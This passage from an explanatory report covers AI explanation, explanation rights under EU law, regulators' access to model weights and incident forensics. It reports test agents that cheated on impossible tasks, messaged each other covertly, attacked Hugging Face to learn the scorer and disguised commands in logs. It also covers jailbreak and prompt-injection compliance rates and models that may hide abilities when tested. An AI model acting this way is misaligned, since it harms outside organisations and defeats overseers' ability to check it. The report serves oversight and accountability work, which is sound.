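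The written reasoning may still affect the answer despite these results. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. An account can leave out one cause and be right about the others, much as a doctor may give two good reasons for a prescription and omit a third. But if the patient would have objected to the third reason, omitting it can do as much harm as giving a false account.

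Faithfulness also seems to depend on the task and the language. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) reports that it rises in languages for which models have less training data. One possible reason is that in those languages a model has to write out reasoning that it could do in English without writing it down. A clinic therefore can't assume that a published faithfulness figure applies to its own patients. *Lie to Me* (2026), a study of open reasoning models, released its prompts and raw outputs, so a deployer could adapt the test.

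Someone who runs the weights can test the reasoning more directly. In 2023 Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut a model's reasoning short, or inserted a mistake into it, and let the model continue from there. If the answer stays the same whatever the reasoning contains, the reasoning probably didn't produce it. The answers depended on the reasoning much more in some tasks than in others. The test requires control over the text the model continues, which the clinic has and a patient doesn't. Some providers of closed models show customers only a summary of the reasoning, which rules out the test.

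Even a faithful explanation may not lead to a better decision. In experiments published in 2021, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with the help of a simple model. Some participants saw all the model's calculations, and others saw only its predictions. Those who saw the calculations were better at predicting the model's estimates. But they were no better at following the model when it was right, and they were worse at noticing when it was badly wrong, perhaps because the extra information distracted them.

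Also in 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people judge the tone of reviews and answer questions from a law school entrance test with help from an AI assistant that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the assistant's answer, whether or not it was correct. People who saw explanations did no better overall than people who saw only how confident the assistant was. This resembles the result for the Portuguese job counsellors, who gained confidence while their decisions got somewhat worse.

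Other studies suggest how to avoid the problem. Zana Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that people relied less on wrong advice if the software made them think first, for instance by asking for their own decision before showing the AI's. Participants liked these designs least, so choosing a design by user satisfaction would have meant choosing a worse one. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues had people solve mazes with an AI's help, and reported in 2023 that explanations did reduce blind reliance when they made a hard answer easy to check.

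Most participants in such experiments are paid volunteers who risk nothing by being wrong, and a nurse may be more careful. Still, the maze study suggests that the clinic should give patients evidence they can check. A link to the line about ibuprofen in the warfarin leaflet lets the man see in a few seconds that the advice is wrong, whereas a paragraph of fluent reasoning about back pain gives him nothing to check. The clinic doesn't need to understand the model's weights to provide either.

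### What affected people are told

The woman with chest pain, or someone refused a loan, may never see the chatbot's reasoning. Organisations more often give such people a list of the factors that counted for or against them (feature attributions) or tell them what would have led to a different decision (a counterfactual).

A simple scoring rule shows how the two differ. Suppose a lender calculates

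score = income / 100 − repayments / 20 + 2 × years in current job

with income and existing loan repayments in euros a month, and accepts anyone who scores at least 10. An applicant earns €2,400, repays €450 and has been in her job for a year. Her score is 24 − 22.5 + 2 = 3.5, so the lender refuses her.

An attribution compares her with someone else, usually the average applicant. If the average applicant earns €3,000, repays €300 and has been in the same job for five years, the average score is 30 − 15 + 10 = 25. Her income accounts for −6 of the difference, her repayments for −7.5 and her time in the job for −8, a total of −21.5. Her short time in the job appears to be the main reason for her lower score.

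But suppose the lender compares her with a typical applicant who has also just started work, earns €2,600 and repays €200. Her income now accounts for −2, her repayments for −12.5 and her time in the job for 0. Both attributions are correct. The lender can change the apparent main reason by choosing another comparison, and the applicant won't notice unless the lender says in the letter which one it used.

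A counterfactual doesn't require comparing the applicant with an average one. She was 6.5 points short, so she would have passed with an income of €3,050, repayments of €320, or another three and a quarter years in the job. The repayments are probably the easiest of these to change. The lender could still mislead her by mentioning only the income, and a counterfactual about a past decision doesn't guarantee that the lender will use the same rule next year.

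Anyone can do the sums for this rule by hand. With a language model, the lender has to run the model on altered applications, which requires only queries. A lender that has the weights can also test them on the exact version that made the decision.

### The right to an explanation

In the European Union, Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them, at least when software makes the decision alone and the effects are legal or similarly serious. People can also contest most such decisions and demand that a human review them. These rules can apply even when an employee is involved. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the EU held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if someone else relies heavily on it.

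In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court explained what counts as meaningful information. A mobile phone company had refused a contract worth €10 a month to a woman the judgment calls CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. The agency told her it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that showed very good credit standing, which was inconsistent with the refusal.

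CK won a ruling that the agency owed her more information, but the authority responsible for enforcing it decided that the agency had already done enough. The Viennese court that heard her challenge appointed an expert, who thought the agency should disclose the data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had given CK for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to provide a list of scores from the six months before and after CK's own, so that CK could check all this.

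The Court of Justice instead held that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula, such as an algorithm, nor a detailed description of every step would meet this requirement, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The agency must still explain a complex system. CK has to be able to understand which of her personal data the agency used and, as the Court's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) adds, how it used them. The Court suggested that the Viennese court could accept a counterfactual, which describes the extent to which different personal data would have led to a different result.

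The judgment's reasoning must also apply to model weights, though it doesn't mention them. If a short formula is too hard to follow, so is a file of several billion numbers. A lender can't answer an applicant by telling her that she may download its open-weight model. Sending her the model's stated reasons wouldn't be enough either, unless the lender has some evidence that they describe what the system did.

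Companies also can't refuse simply by calling the information a trade secret. They must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the applicant's. The Court of Justice of the EU ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access when trade secrets were at stake. A judge may therefore see a closed model's weights even if the applicant doesn't.

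Article 86 of the AI Act adds a second right. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 86* page, people can ask a deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions that a person made based on the system's output, as the nurse did. The system must be on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and the decision must have legal or similarly serious effects that the person asking considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where EU law doesn't already provide it, which is why a contribution published by the research programme AlgoSoc argues that it may have limited effect alongside the GDPR.

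The list of high-risk systems includes those that assess people's creditworthiness, as the trade association Leaseurope notes in *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026), and those used for emergency patient triage. A clinic's chatbot that sorts requests for ordinary appointments may or may not count as emergency triage, but the clinic would find it hard to deny that chest pain can be an emergency.

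It is unclear when Article 86 starts to apply. The Austrian social affairs ministry's consumer manual (Sozialministerium, 2025) gave the date as 2 August 2026. The amendments of July 2026 kept that date for the chapter that contains Article 86 (Future of Life Institute, *Article 113*), but postponed the rules that classify listed systems as high-risk to 2 December 2027. Article 86 depends on that classification, so the right seems to have nothing to apply to until then, although it could also be read as having applied since August.

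Another amendment could matter more to the applicant. Under the revised Article 111, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act will apply to operators of high-risk systems already in use on that date only if the systems' design changes significantly afterwards. (Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.) A private lender that introduces a system in 2026 and never significantly changes its design might never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86. It would still owe one under the GDPR if the decision was automated.

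### A refused loan

Suppose the lender replaces its scoring rule with an open-weight language model. The model reads each application along with passages from the lender's internal documents, writes a short reason, and estimates the chance that the applicant won't repay. The software refuses anyone whose estimate is above 25%. It refuses the same applicant, who earns €2,400 and repays €450, and she asks why. The model's recorded reason is that her repayments are high for her income.

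The lender should not copy that sentence into a letter before testing it. It retrieves the logged application, loads the saved version of the system, and runs it 20 times, because the estimate varies a little. It then changes one fact at a time and takes the average of 20 runs for each version. The results might be:

| Change to the application | Average estimate | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | Refuse |
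| Income of €2,900 instead of €2,400 | 26% | Refuse |
| Repayments of €250 instead of €450 | 23% | Accept |
| Five years in the job instead of one | 29% | Refuse |
| A postcode in another district | 24% | Accept |

The model's explanation was true but incomplete. Lower repayments would have got the applicant the loan, but so would a different address, which the explanation left out.

The lender next has to find out where the effect of the postcode comes from. It gives the application to the bare model with a one-line instruction, and changing the postcode moves the estimate by less than a point. Adding the lender's full instructions makes no difference. When the lender adds the retrieved documents, the effect returns. One of them is an old memo that lists districts where many customers fell behind on payments. Without the memo, the applicant's estimate is 24%, and the software accepts her.

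An outside expert who downloaded the same model and tested it for bias by postcode would have found nothing. The lender found the cause without examining any activations. Inspection might have been useful if the effect had remained in the bare model and persisted after the lender removed the postcode from applications. The model might then have been inferring the district from something else, such as the name of an employer, and patching could have helped show where it picked this up.

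The lender can now write the applicant a useful letter. It should tell her that software made the decision using her income, repayments, time in her job and postcode. It should explain that an internal document led the software to treat her district as a higher risk, and that the software would have accepted her with a different postcode. It should also say how much lower her repayments needed to be to change the result, which the lender can find by repeating the test in smaller steps. This seems to be the kind of explanation the Court had in mind. If the lender considers the memo a trade secret, it can ask the authority or a court to decide how much she may see, but it can't decide on its own to leave the postcode out of the letter.

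The applicant can then contest the refusal and ask for a person to review it. She shouldn't have to, since the lender already knows that the memo caused the refusal, and it probably caused others too. If the lender kept the applications and the version of the system that processed them, it can remove the memo and rerun every application that the software refused while the memo was in the collection.

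## What regulators can do with weights

A lender that reruns refused applications to correct its own mistake is unlikely to have the result disputed, but a regulator investigating that lender may have to defend its findings in court against the lender's experts. The regulator has to show that it tested the model that made the decisions and that someone else could repeat the test. The weights make both easier to show, but many questions a regulator has to settle depend on records that aren't in the weights.

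### From a legal question to a finding

A regulator should start with a question that matters under a specific law, because the question determines what access it needs. "Is this model safe?" is too vague. The table lists some narrower questions.

| Question | Access that answers it | Role of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Does the clinic's chatbot tell women with chest pain to wait more often than men? | The deployed chatbot, with enough queries | None |
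| Which version told the man on warfarin to take ibuprofen? | The clinic's logs and its model file | The regulator compares the file with known versions |
| Can someone remove a model's safeguards with a little further training? | The weights, or a way to fine-tune the model | Essential unless the developer offers fine-tuning |
| Does a model hide an ability when it recognises a test? | Activations, a way to change them, and records of ordinary use | Useful, though supervised access may be enough |
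| Did the developer leave a failed safety test out of its report? | Test records and interviews with staff | None |

The regulator also needs a standard for judging what it finds. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice in 3 of 1,000 conversations, access to the weights won't show whether that is too many. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that access is necessary, but that developers still largely decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive test, and when to stop testing. It proposes a public list of such choices, which would require developers to disclose what they decided but would not require any particular decision.

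Once it has access, the regulator should confirm that it has the right model and run behavioural tests. It needs to inspect the model's internals only if the tests leave a legally relevant question unanswered. It has to record the exact inputs, outputs, settings and software versions throughout, so that the developer's experts can repeat the work and look for errors.

### Confirming which model was tested

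Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. An AI developer could similarly give the regulator a more cautious model than the one its customers use.

If the regulator has access to the servers that run the model, it can compute the checksum of the weights there and compare it with the checksum of the file it received. It should do this itself, since a checksum reported by the developer proves little. A mismatch doesn't prove deception, because the checksum also changes if the developer compresses the weights for its servers. In that case, the regulator would have to repeat the compression and compare again.

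Without access to the servers, the regulator can compare behaviour. Suppose it asks the public service to name a painkiller in one word, 1,000 times, and then asks the supplied model the same thing. The public service answers "ibuprofen" 46% of the time and the supplied model 38%. With p₁ and p₂ for the two rates, p for their average and n for the number of queries to each, the size of the gap relative to chance variation is

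z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(2p(1 − p) / n) = 0.08 / √(2 × 0.42 × 0.58 / 1,000) ≈ 3.6

If the two were the same, a gap this large would occur only about three times in ten thousand. The regulator would still have to rule out hidden instructions and different sampling settings before accusing the developer.

A match is weaker evidence than a mismatch, because two versions could give the same answer to every question the regulator asks and differ only when a certain trigger appears. The regulator can make cheating harder by picking real requests at random from logs that predate its investigation and running them on the supplied model.

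A developer may replace a model after an incident, before anyone investigates. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) therefore calls for "model version attestation", a verifiable, time-stamped record that links an output to the model version, configuration and retrieved documents that produced it. Without one, an outside investigator has to assume that the model under examination is the one that caused the harm. The AI Act requires some systems to keep logs but doesn't define such a record. A cryptographic commitment like the one Kroll and colleagues proposed for decision rules could identify the model, though the record would also have to cover the rest of the system.

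### What the European Commission can demand

The European Commission's AI Office supervises providers of general-purpose models. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, it can evaluate a model to check whether the provider complies with the Act, if the information it has requested is insufficient. It can also investigate the systemic risks of the most capable models, for instance after a warning from its scientific panel. It must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. When it requests access to a model, it must give the provider the legal basis, the reasons, the deadline and the fines for refusing.

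Article 92 mentions programming interfaces and source code but not weights. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) fills in the details. It took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page. The Commission may now require:

- the model's weights and source code;
- internal access, including every level of access that the provider's own employees have;
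- access to the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the ability to inspect and modify the system's state while interacting with the model.

The last item should allow methods such as steering and patching, although the Regulation doesn't define "system state". The comparison with employees is useful because a provider can't easily refuse to supply a tool its own researchers use every day. The Commission can also set a minimum speed, so that a provider can't nominally grant full access but answer only ten queries an hour.

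The Regulation doesn't require the weights to leave the provider's premises. Each decision has to specify the technical means and conditions, so the Commission could choose supervised access. It can also require the provider to switch off any logging of what the evaluators do, as far as necessary to keep the evaluation reliable and confidential, which keeps the test questions secret from the provider. But the Commission's own records may then be the only ones, and any gaps in them will help the provider challenge the findings.

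The European Commission appears not to have used its power to demand access to a model yet. It describes technical discussions with providers as its preferred first step and reserves its formal powers, including fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover and withdrawal of a model from the market, for cases where discussions aren't enough. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

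OpenAI and Anthropic received such requests after their AI agents broke into outside organisations during tests in the summer. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a report that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office considered them insufficient. In November the Commission asked for more information, including how many incidents had occurred and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also describes an open letter urging the EU to follow up its information requests with evaluations. On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies, and *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that formal proceedings could begin that month.

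The Act may not cover these incidents. It exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers told reporters that the AI Office therefore has no authority over what happened in the tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the same doubt about models that escape a test environment. The lawyers' reading fits the purpose of the exemption, which is to leave laboratories free to experiment. But a model that breaks into another company's computers during a test has effects outside the laboratory, and at least one of the models involved in OpenAI's incident was also a commercial product. If the lawyers are right, the Commission could not demand the weights of an unreleased model that had already done harm, though it could demand those of a released model to find out what it might do.

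### American access and tests of published weights

The US federal government relies more on voluntary access. An executive order of June 2026 called for a framework that would let the government examine leading models up to 30 days before release. An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, argues that the arrangement has become a licensing system in practice. In November The Information reported that the administration refused to release information about the framework, so outsiders can't tell whether the government receives weights or only sends queries. Goyal and colleagues note that some bills in Congress would require audits of the leading companies.

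Early access can be valuable even without weights. In 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST, tested OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI reported that CAISI found two new security flaws. An attacker could have combined them with a way of hijacking the agent to take control of the computer it was using. The flaws concerned the whole system, so the weights alone would not have revealed them.

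When a developer publishes a model's weights, a government can test the model without the developer's cooperation. In September 2025 CAISI, a US government body, published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It had downloaded them, run them on its own servers and compared them with four American models on 19 tests. When the testers used a common trick to get around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also, on average, 12 times more likely than those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working on.

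Because CAISI ran downloaded copies of DeepSeek's models, DeepSeek couldn't refuse access, see the questions or substitute another model. CAISI tested the models' behaviour and published no analysis of their activations or weights. Its results apply to the downloaded models and not necessarily to DeepSeek's own app. American officials presented the evaluation as evidence of American superiority, which gives others a reason to repeat it. They can rerun the public tests on the published weights, but CAISI kept some of its tests private.

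### The inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in

The best-documented outside investigation of an AI incident so far was done without access to the weights and without legal powers. In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to test how well its models could exploit security flaws. Each agent was supposed to work alone. Some had impossible tasks and looked for ways to cheat, and they found that they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents used the store this way, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

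OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to its offices to investigate the behaviour of AI agents. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) are unusually frank about their terms in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They had six days and agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, including what the agents did, how they reasoned and collaborated, and whether they concealed their actions. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. It allowed them to quote only thirty passages of the agents' reasoning word for word, although their private report contained more than a hundred.

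The investigators also couldn't query the main model involved. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers had no access either. This was a sensible precaution, but it meant the investigators couldn't rerun the same situation with one thing changed, for example to test whether clearer instructions would have stopped the attack. They had also agreed not to investigate whether the agents would have done anything worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced this behaviour.

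The investigators did receive more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. The time they had with these records affected their findings. They were initially going to spend two days with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a sample tends to leave out agents that used the board but didn't join the attack. After the investigators pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied 1,196 transcripts that it had selected more broadly. During the last visit, they discovered that a word they had taken for a phase of a joint project was the name of an agent. They also checked the new data by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the agents that had written them, and estimated that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of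 the board's relevant activity.

The investigators, Wijk and colleagues, considered the exercise an excellent precedent. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* accuses OpenAI of imposing very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wants investigators to have the same kind of access and editorial independence as the US agency that investigates air crashes. Wijk and colleagues worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. They admit that this influenced some decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. An investigator with a legal right to access would have less reason to worry about this.

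No American law required anyone even to report the incident. Goyal and colleagues explain that California's law on frontier models, SB 53, requires developers to report only "critical safety incidents", a narrow category that covers death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wanted investigators to find out whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. It estimated that a full investigation could take weeks or months. Investigators would need the model, earlier checkpoints and the training records as well as the logs.

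### Evidence that only logs contain

The same is true of smaller incidents. Weights show what a model can do, but they don't record what anyone asked it or what it answered. Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank the evidence by how quickly it disappears and advise investigators to collect the shortest-lived first. The table adapts their list to the clinic.

| Evidence | How long it lasts | What it could show |
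|---|---|---|
| Activations during the conversation | Less than a second, unless someone records them | What the model represented when it chose ibuprofen |
| The full text that the model received | Until the answer is finished, unless the software logs it | Whether the word "warfarin" reached the model |
| Logs of requests and answers | As long as the clinic keeps them | What the man asked and what the chatbot answered |
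| The clinic's document collection | Until someone edits it | Whether a leaflet recommended ibuprofen |
| Weights | Years | Whether the model tends to make this mistake |
| Training data and records | Years | Where the tendency came from |

An investigator who has the full text, the weights and the settings can recalculate the activations, so she doesn't need a recording of them. But if the clinic didn't log the text of this conversation, she can't recover it from the model, even with full access.

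The victim of an incident usually can't access the evidence that lasts longest. Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate this with an invented financial firm whose AI assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm has the logs and can show that a corrupted document in its collection didn't cause the behaviour by itself. The developer has the weights and training data, and traces the behaviour to poisoned training examples. The regulator has only the outputs of a model the developer has since updated. The paper assigns high confidence to the developer's conclusion, medium confidence to the firm's and low confidence to the regulator's.

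This ranking reflects how much each party can see, but not how far others should trust it. The developer might prefer to blame the firm's documents rather than its own training, and nobody else in the example can check that claim. Dehghantanha and Homayoun also warn that methods for tracing behaviour to training data are often approximate and provide clues, not proof. If the firm used an open-weight model, both it and the regulator could run their own copies, but they would still need the developer's training records. Dehghantanha and Homayoun present their procedure as a first proposal and haven't tested it on real investigations.

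Logs can also be wrong. About 7% of the transcripts in the Hugging Face inquiry contained commands that the agents had disguised as other commands. Wijk and colleagues found only small, obvious examples, but they couldn't rule out that some agents had altered records without leaving a trace. If the system under investigation can write to its own logs, the investigator needs a second set of records that the system can't change.

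### Findings that others can check

A finding about a model's internals is harder to challenge than a count of wrong answers, because few people can tell whether the evidence supports it. Yoo found that an automated auditor wrote plausible reports that cited irrelevant internal evidence, and proposes giving auditors an evidence package. Each entry states which tool produced the evidence, what it shows and what its limits are, and the auditor may cite an entry only if it directly supports a claim. A reviewer who has already worked out the right answer from the source then checks each citation.

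The format alone didn't prevent misuse. Yoo's auditor cited 93% of the available sparse autoencoder readings, which come with readable labels, but only 3% of the steering results. It cited 96% of the readings when they came from the wrong passage. In a separate patching experiment, Yoo found much less than the reports implied. Activations in two layers affected whether the model treated a rule as an obligation, but only at the last token of the prompt, and the effect disappeared when Yoo reworded the instructions. Yoo found no effect from patching on questions about who had authority.

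Regulators should therefore insist on an intervention and a control for any claim about causes. A record for the clinic's chatbot might look like this:

| Part of the record | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model makes too little use of the information that a patient takes a blood thinner |
| Model and settings | Checksum of the weights, the clinic's instructions, the software version |
| Behaviour | 212 unsafe answers to 1,000 questions |
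| Intervention | 31 unsafe answers after the expert strengthened the representation of the blood thinner |
| Control | 205 unsafe answers after an equally large change in an unrelated direction |
| Limits | English questions about one drug |
| Files for repeating the test | All questions, answers and code |

The control, an unrelated change, matters most here. If it had also reduced the unsafe answers to about 30, the expert might only have made the model more cautious about everything.

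Under the European Commission's Regulation, a provider in proceedings that may lead to a fine has at least 21 days to respond with up to 50 pages of comments, plus supporting evidence. It can see the documents behind the preliminary findings, with other parties' business secrets removed. A small number of outside lawyers and technical experts working for the provider can normally see the full versions, on condition that they don't pass them on. These experts could rerun the evaluator's tests, and would probably notice if the evaluator had kept poor records.

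### Assurance, staff and computing power

Regulators can also rely on private auditors, as they do for company accounts. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance, based on how much confidence an audit deserves. The first matches the best current practice, where auditors still depend heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as the minimum for all frontier models, and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The second level requires more non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements, and it covers the company's organisation as well as its models. At the fourth level, an auditor could rule out that the company had deceived it about anything important. Brundage and colleagues consider the third and fourth levels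 unachievable with present methods.

The access they describe deepens as the level rises, and it includes model internals, training processes, the company's use of computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. An auditor who received only the weights would therefore have a small part of that access. They also want every finding to state the conditions under which it holds, and to expire when those conditions change. A finding about a chatbot that the company keeps updating may expire within days.

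All of this work requires staff, and the AI Office unit that evaluates models had 36 when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* gives a similar figure for everyone in the Office who works on AI safety. The Commission can bring in outside experts, including members of the 60-person panel described in its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (European Commission, 2026). Before appointing them, it must consider whether they had contracts with AI providers in at least the previous 12 months. This protects the experts' independence but may exclude many of the people who know these models best.

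Computing power is the other constraint. The three investigators at OpenAI used about $400,000 worth of free AI access in six days, because most of the transcripts were too long for people to read and AI agents read them instead. The agents made mistakes that the investigators didn't notice for some time. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which some of the agents on the message board had also used. An investigator with its own budget could have had another company's model check the analysis.

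Receiving the weights adds to these costs. To run one copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro at 16 bits per weight, a regulator would need at least 70 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, a common size. Working on the developer's servers avoids this expense but makes the regulator depend on the company it is investigating. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading companies, which would give a few people deep access. Goyal and colleagues contrast such embedded evaluators with a larger number of outside auditors, who would see less but be more independent. A regulator could use both, and have the outside auditors repeat any of the embedded evaluators' tests that only require querying the model.

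### Trade secrets and security

Companies object that access exposes their trade secrets. Weights are very expensive to train, and an expert who had seen them could later work for a competitor. Goyal and colleagues add that even ordinary queries can reveal a model's characteristics or personal data it was trained on, or help a competitor train a copy, so on this view every additional form of access needs a justification.

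European law partly reflects this argument by requiring that access be appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation. If the Commission wanted to know only whether a chatbot treats men and women alike, a provider could reasonably ask why the Commission needed the weights. The appointed experts must also keep what they learn confidential and maintain security procedures. A company that claims secrecy must identify the confidential passages if the Commission asks, or the Commission may treat them as not confidential.

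Brundage and colleagues point out that companies routinely show sensitive information to financial auditors, possible buyers and the security testers they hire. They suggest letting only part of an audit team see the most sensitive material, at the company's offices, or having an AI system summarise it for the auditors. Using AI summaries seems premature after the Hugging Face inquiry, where AI analysis was one of the main sources of error.

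The security objection is more serious, though it doesn't apply to open-weight models. Someone who steals a closed model's weights can remove its safeguards, and the developer can't get the copy back. Storing the weights in more places gives thieves more targets, and a regulator's computers may be less secure than the developer's. This is a good argument for examining the most capable closed models on the developer's premises, but not for refusing access altogether.

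Switching off the developer's logging would help keep the regulator's test questions confidential, but it might also stop the developer from noticing that someone was copying the weights. The Commission could instead ask an independent party to keep the logs sealed and open them only if there were signs of theft.

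## What researchers can do with published weights and with supervised access

Unlike the European Commission, researchers can't compel a company to give them access to its models. They can download published weights or accept the terms that the developer of a closed model offers. If Casper and colleagues are right that researchers with strong supervised access can use every method they could use with the weights, the choice between the two mostly affects who can do the research and whether anyone else can check it.

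### What publication adds

Suppose a researcher reports that strengthening the representation of the blood thinner cuts the clinic model's unsafe answers from 212 in 1,000 to 31. A laboratory that doubts the result can download the same file in five years, compare checksums and repeat the experiment. If she had used a closed service, the provider might have updated or withdrawn the model by then. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside teams need continued access to the same version, even after the developer has replaced it, to replicate each other's results.

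A researcher who has the weights can ask as many questions as her hardware allows, whereas a closed service may cap the rate so low that she can't collect enough answers. She may also need to ask fewer questions. If the model must name a painkiller in one word, she can sample 1,000 answers to estimate how often it picks ibuprofen to within about 3 percentage points. With the weights, she can calculate the exact probability in one run. She can also do this with a closed service if it returns token probabilities.

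A researcher with published weights can also use any method, including those invented after the model's release. The Jacobian lens, for example, dates from 2026 and needs gradients. Researchers could apply it immediately to open models that were already public, but an earlier interface that returned only activations would not have supported it. A researcher with the weights also doesn't have to worry that a provider will suspend her account for trying to break its safeguards. Brundage and colleagues want legal protection for good-faith safety research on closed models, which researchers wouldn't need if they could rely on providers to tolerate that research.

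### An audit of power-grid models

A published weight file is rarely enough by itself, as a November 2026 audit of models for running power grids shows. Grid operators must decide how much each power station should generate to keep total costs low and every line and voltage within its limits. Neural networks can approximate this calculation quickly. Their input is a file describing the grid, and some of its contents are arbitrary, such as the order in which it lists the buses (the points where lines, generators and customers connect).

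Peng and Nair (2026), in *Metamorphic testing of learned AC optimal power flow surrogates reveals representation dependence*, tested whether such choices affect the answer. They rewrote grid files in thirteen ways that leave the underlying problem the same, ran the models on both versions, and translated the predictions back. If the new file lists buses 1, 2 and 3 in the order 3, 1, 2, for example, the model should predict the same three voltages in that order. For each of four kinds of output, such as voltage and generated power, they averaged the absolute differences between the two predictions. The model failed if

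largest average difference / 10⁻⁶ > 1

All 17 configurations failed at least six of the thirteen tests. The threshold is strict, but that doesn't explain the results, because all 17 still failed at least four tests when it was a thousand times looser.

Two of the 17 were trained models with published weights: GridSFM-Open from Microsoft and LUMINA-2M from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. The other 15 had random weights and served to test particular designs. Peng and Nair compared the two trained models with untrained copies on five grids. Training removed none of the failures, and it made the discrepancy larger in 55 of 60 comparisons for GridSFM and 50 of 58 for LUMINA. However, an untrained network can look consistent just because it gives nearly the same output for every input.

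Just reordering the rows in the file changed the generating cost implied by GridSFM's predictions by a median of 23.4%. This change does not measure what an operator would have lost, because the predictions violated the physical constraints.

To find the cause, Peng and Nair read GridSFM's source code and substituted intermediate values, much as in patching. In one case, relabelling the buses produced a discrepancy score of 30.48. Replacing some of the features the software computes from the file lowered the score only to 30.47. When they also replaced the features that describe loops in the grid, it fell to 0.00005. The way the software built those loop features depended on the order of the rows. Peng and Nair found three other likely causes, including an indexing bug, all in the code that prepares the input. Some of the other tests still showed large discrepancies after the same substitutions,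 and nobody has yet retrained the model with the faults repaired.

The table shows which released items each finding depended on.

| Finding | What it depended on | Possible with the weight file alone? |
|---|---|---|
| The design doesn't guarantee consistent answers | Code for the model and for preparing the input, with random weights | No, but it didn't need the trained weights either |
| The trained model gives inconsistent answers | Trained weights, input-preparation code, normalisation statistics, column order, and the meaning of each output | No |
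| Training made most discrepancies larger | All of these, plus untrained copies | No |
| Much of the discrepancy arises before the data reaches the network | Source code and intermediate values | No, because the faults aren't in the weights |
| GridSFM has 15,148,227 parameters | Trained weights | Yes |

An auditor needs the normalisation statistics because such networks usually receive rescaled numbers. If the average demand in the training data was 50 megawatts and the standard deviation was 20, the software would turn a demand of 90 into (90 − 50) / 20 = 2. An auditor who didn't know this might enter 90. If she didn't know the order of the columns, she might enter the demand in the column for voltage. Either way, the network would still produce an answer, and she couldn't tell her own mistake from a fault in the model.

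A third model, GridFM, had public code, but Peng and Nair found no compatible trained weights, so they could test only its design. Whether the trained model has the same faults remains unknown.

Their most basic finding, that a trained model gives inconsistent answers, didn't strictly require published weights. They say a hosted service would be enough if it kept a fixed version of the model and documented its inputs and outputs. They also suggest that developers of closed models run the public tests themselves and publish signed results. A signature would show that nobody had altered the results afterwards, but not that the developer had run the tests properly.

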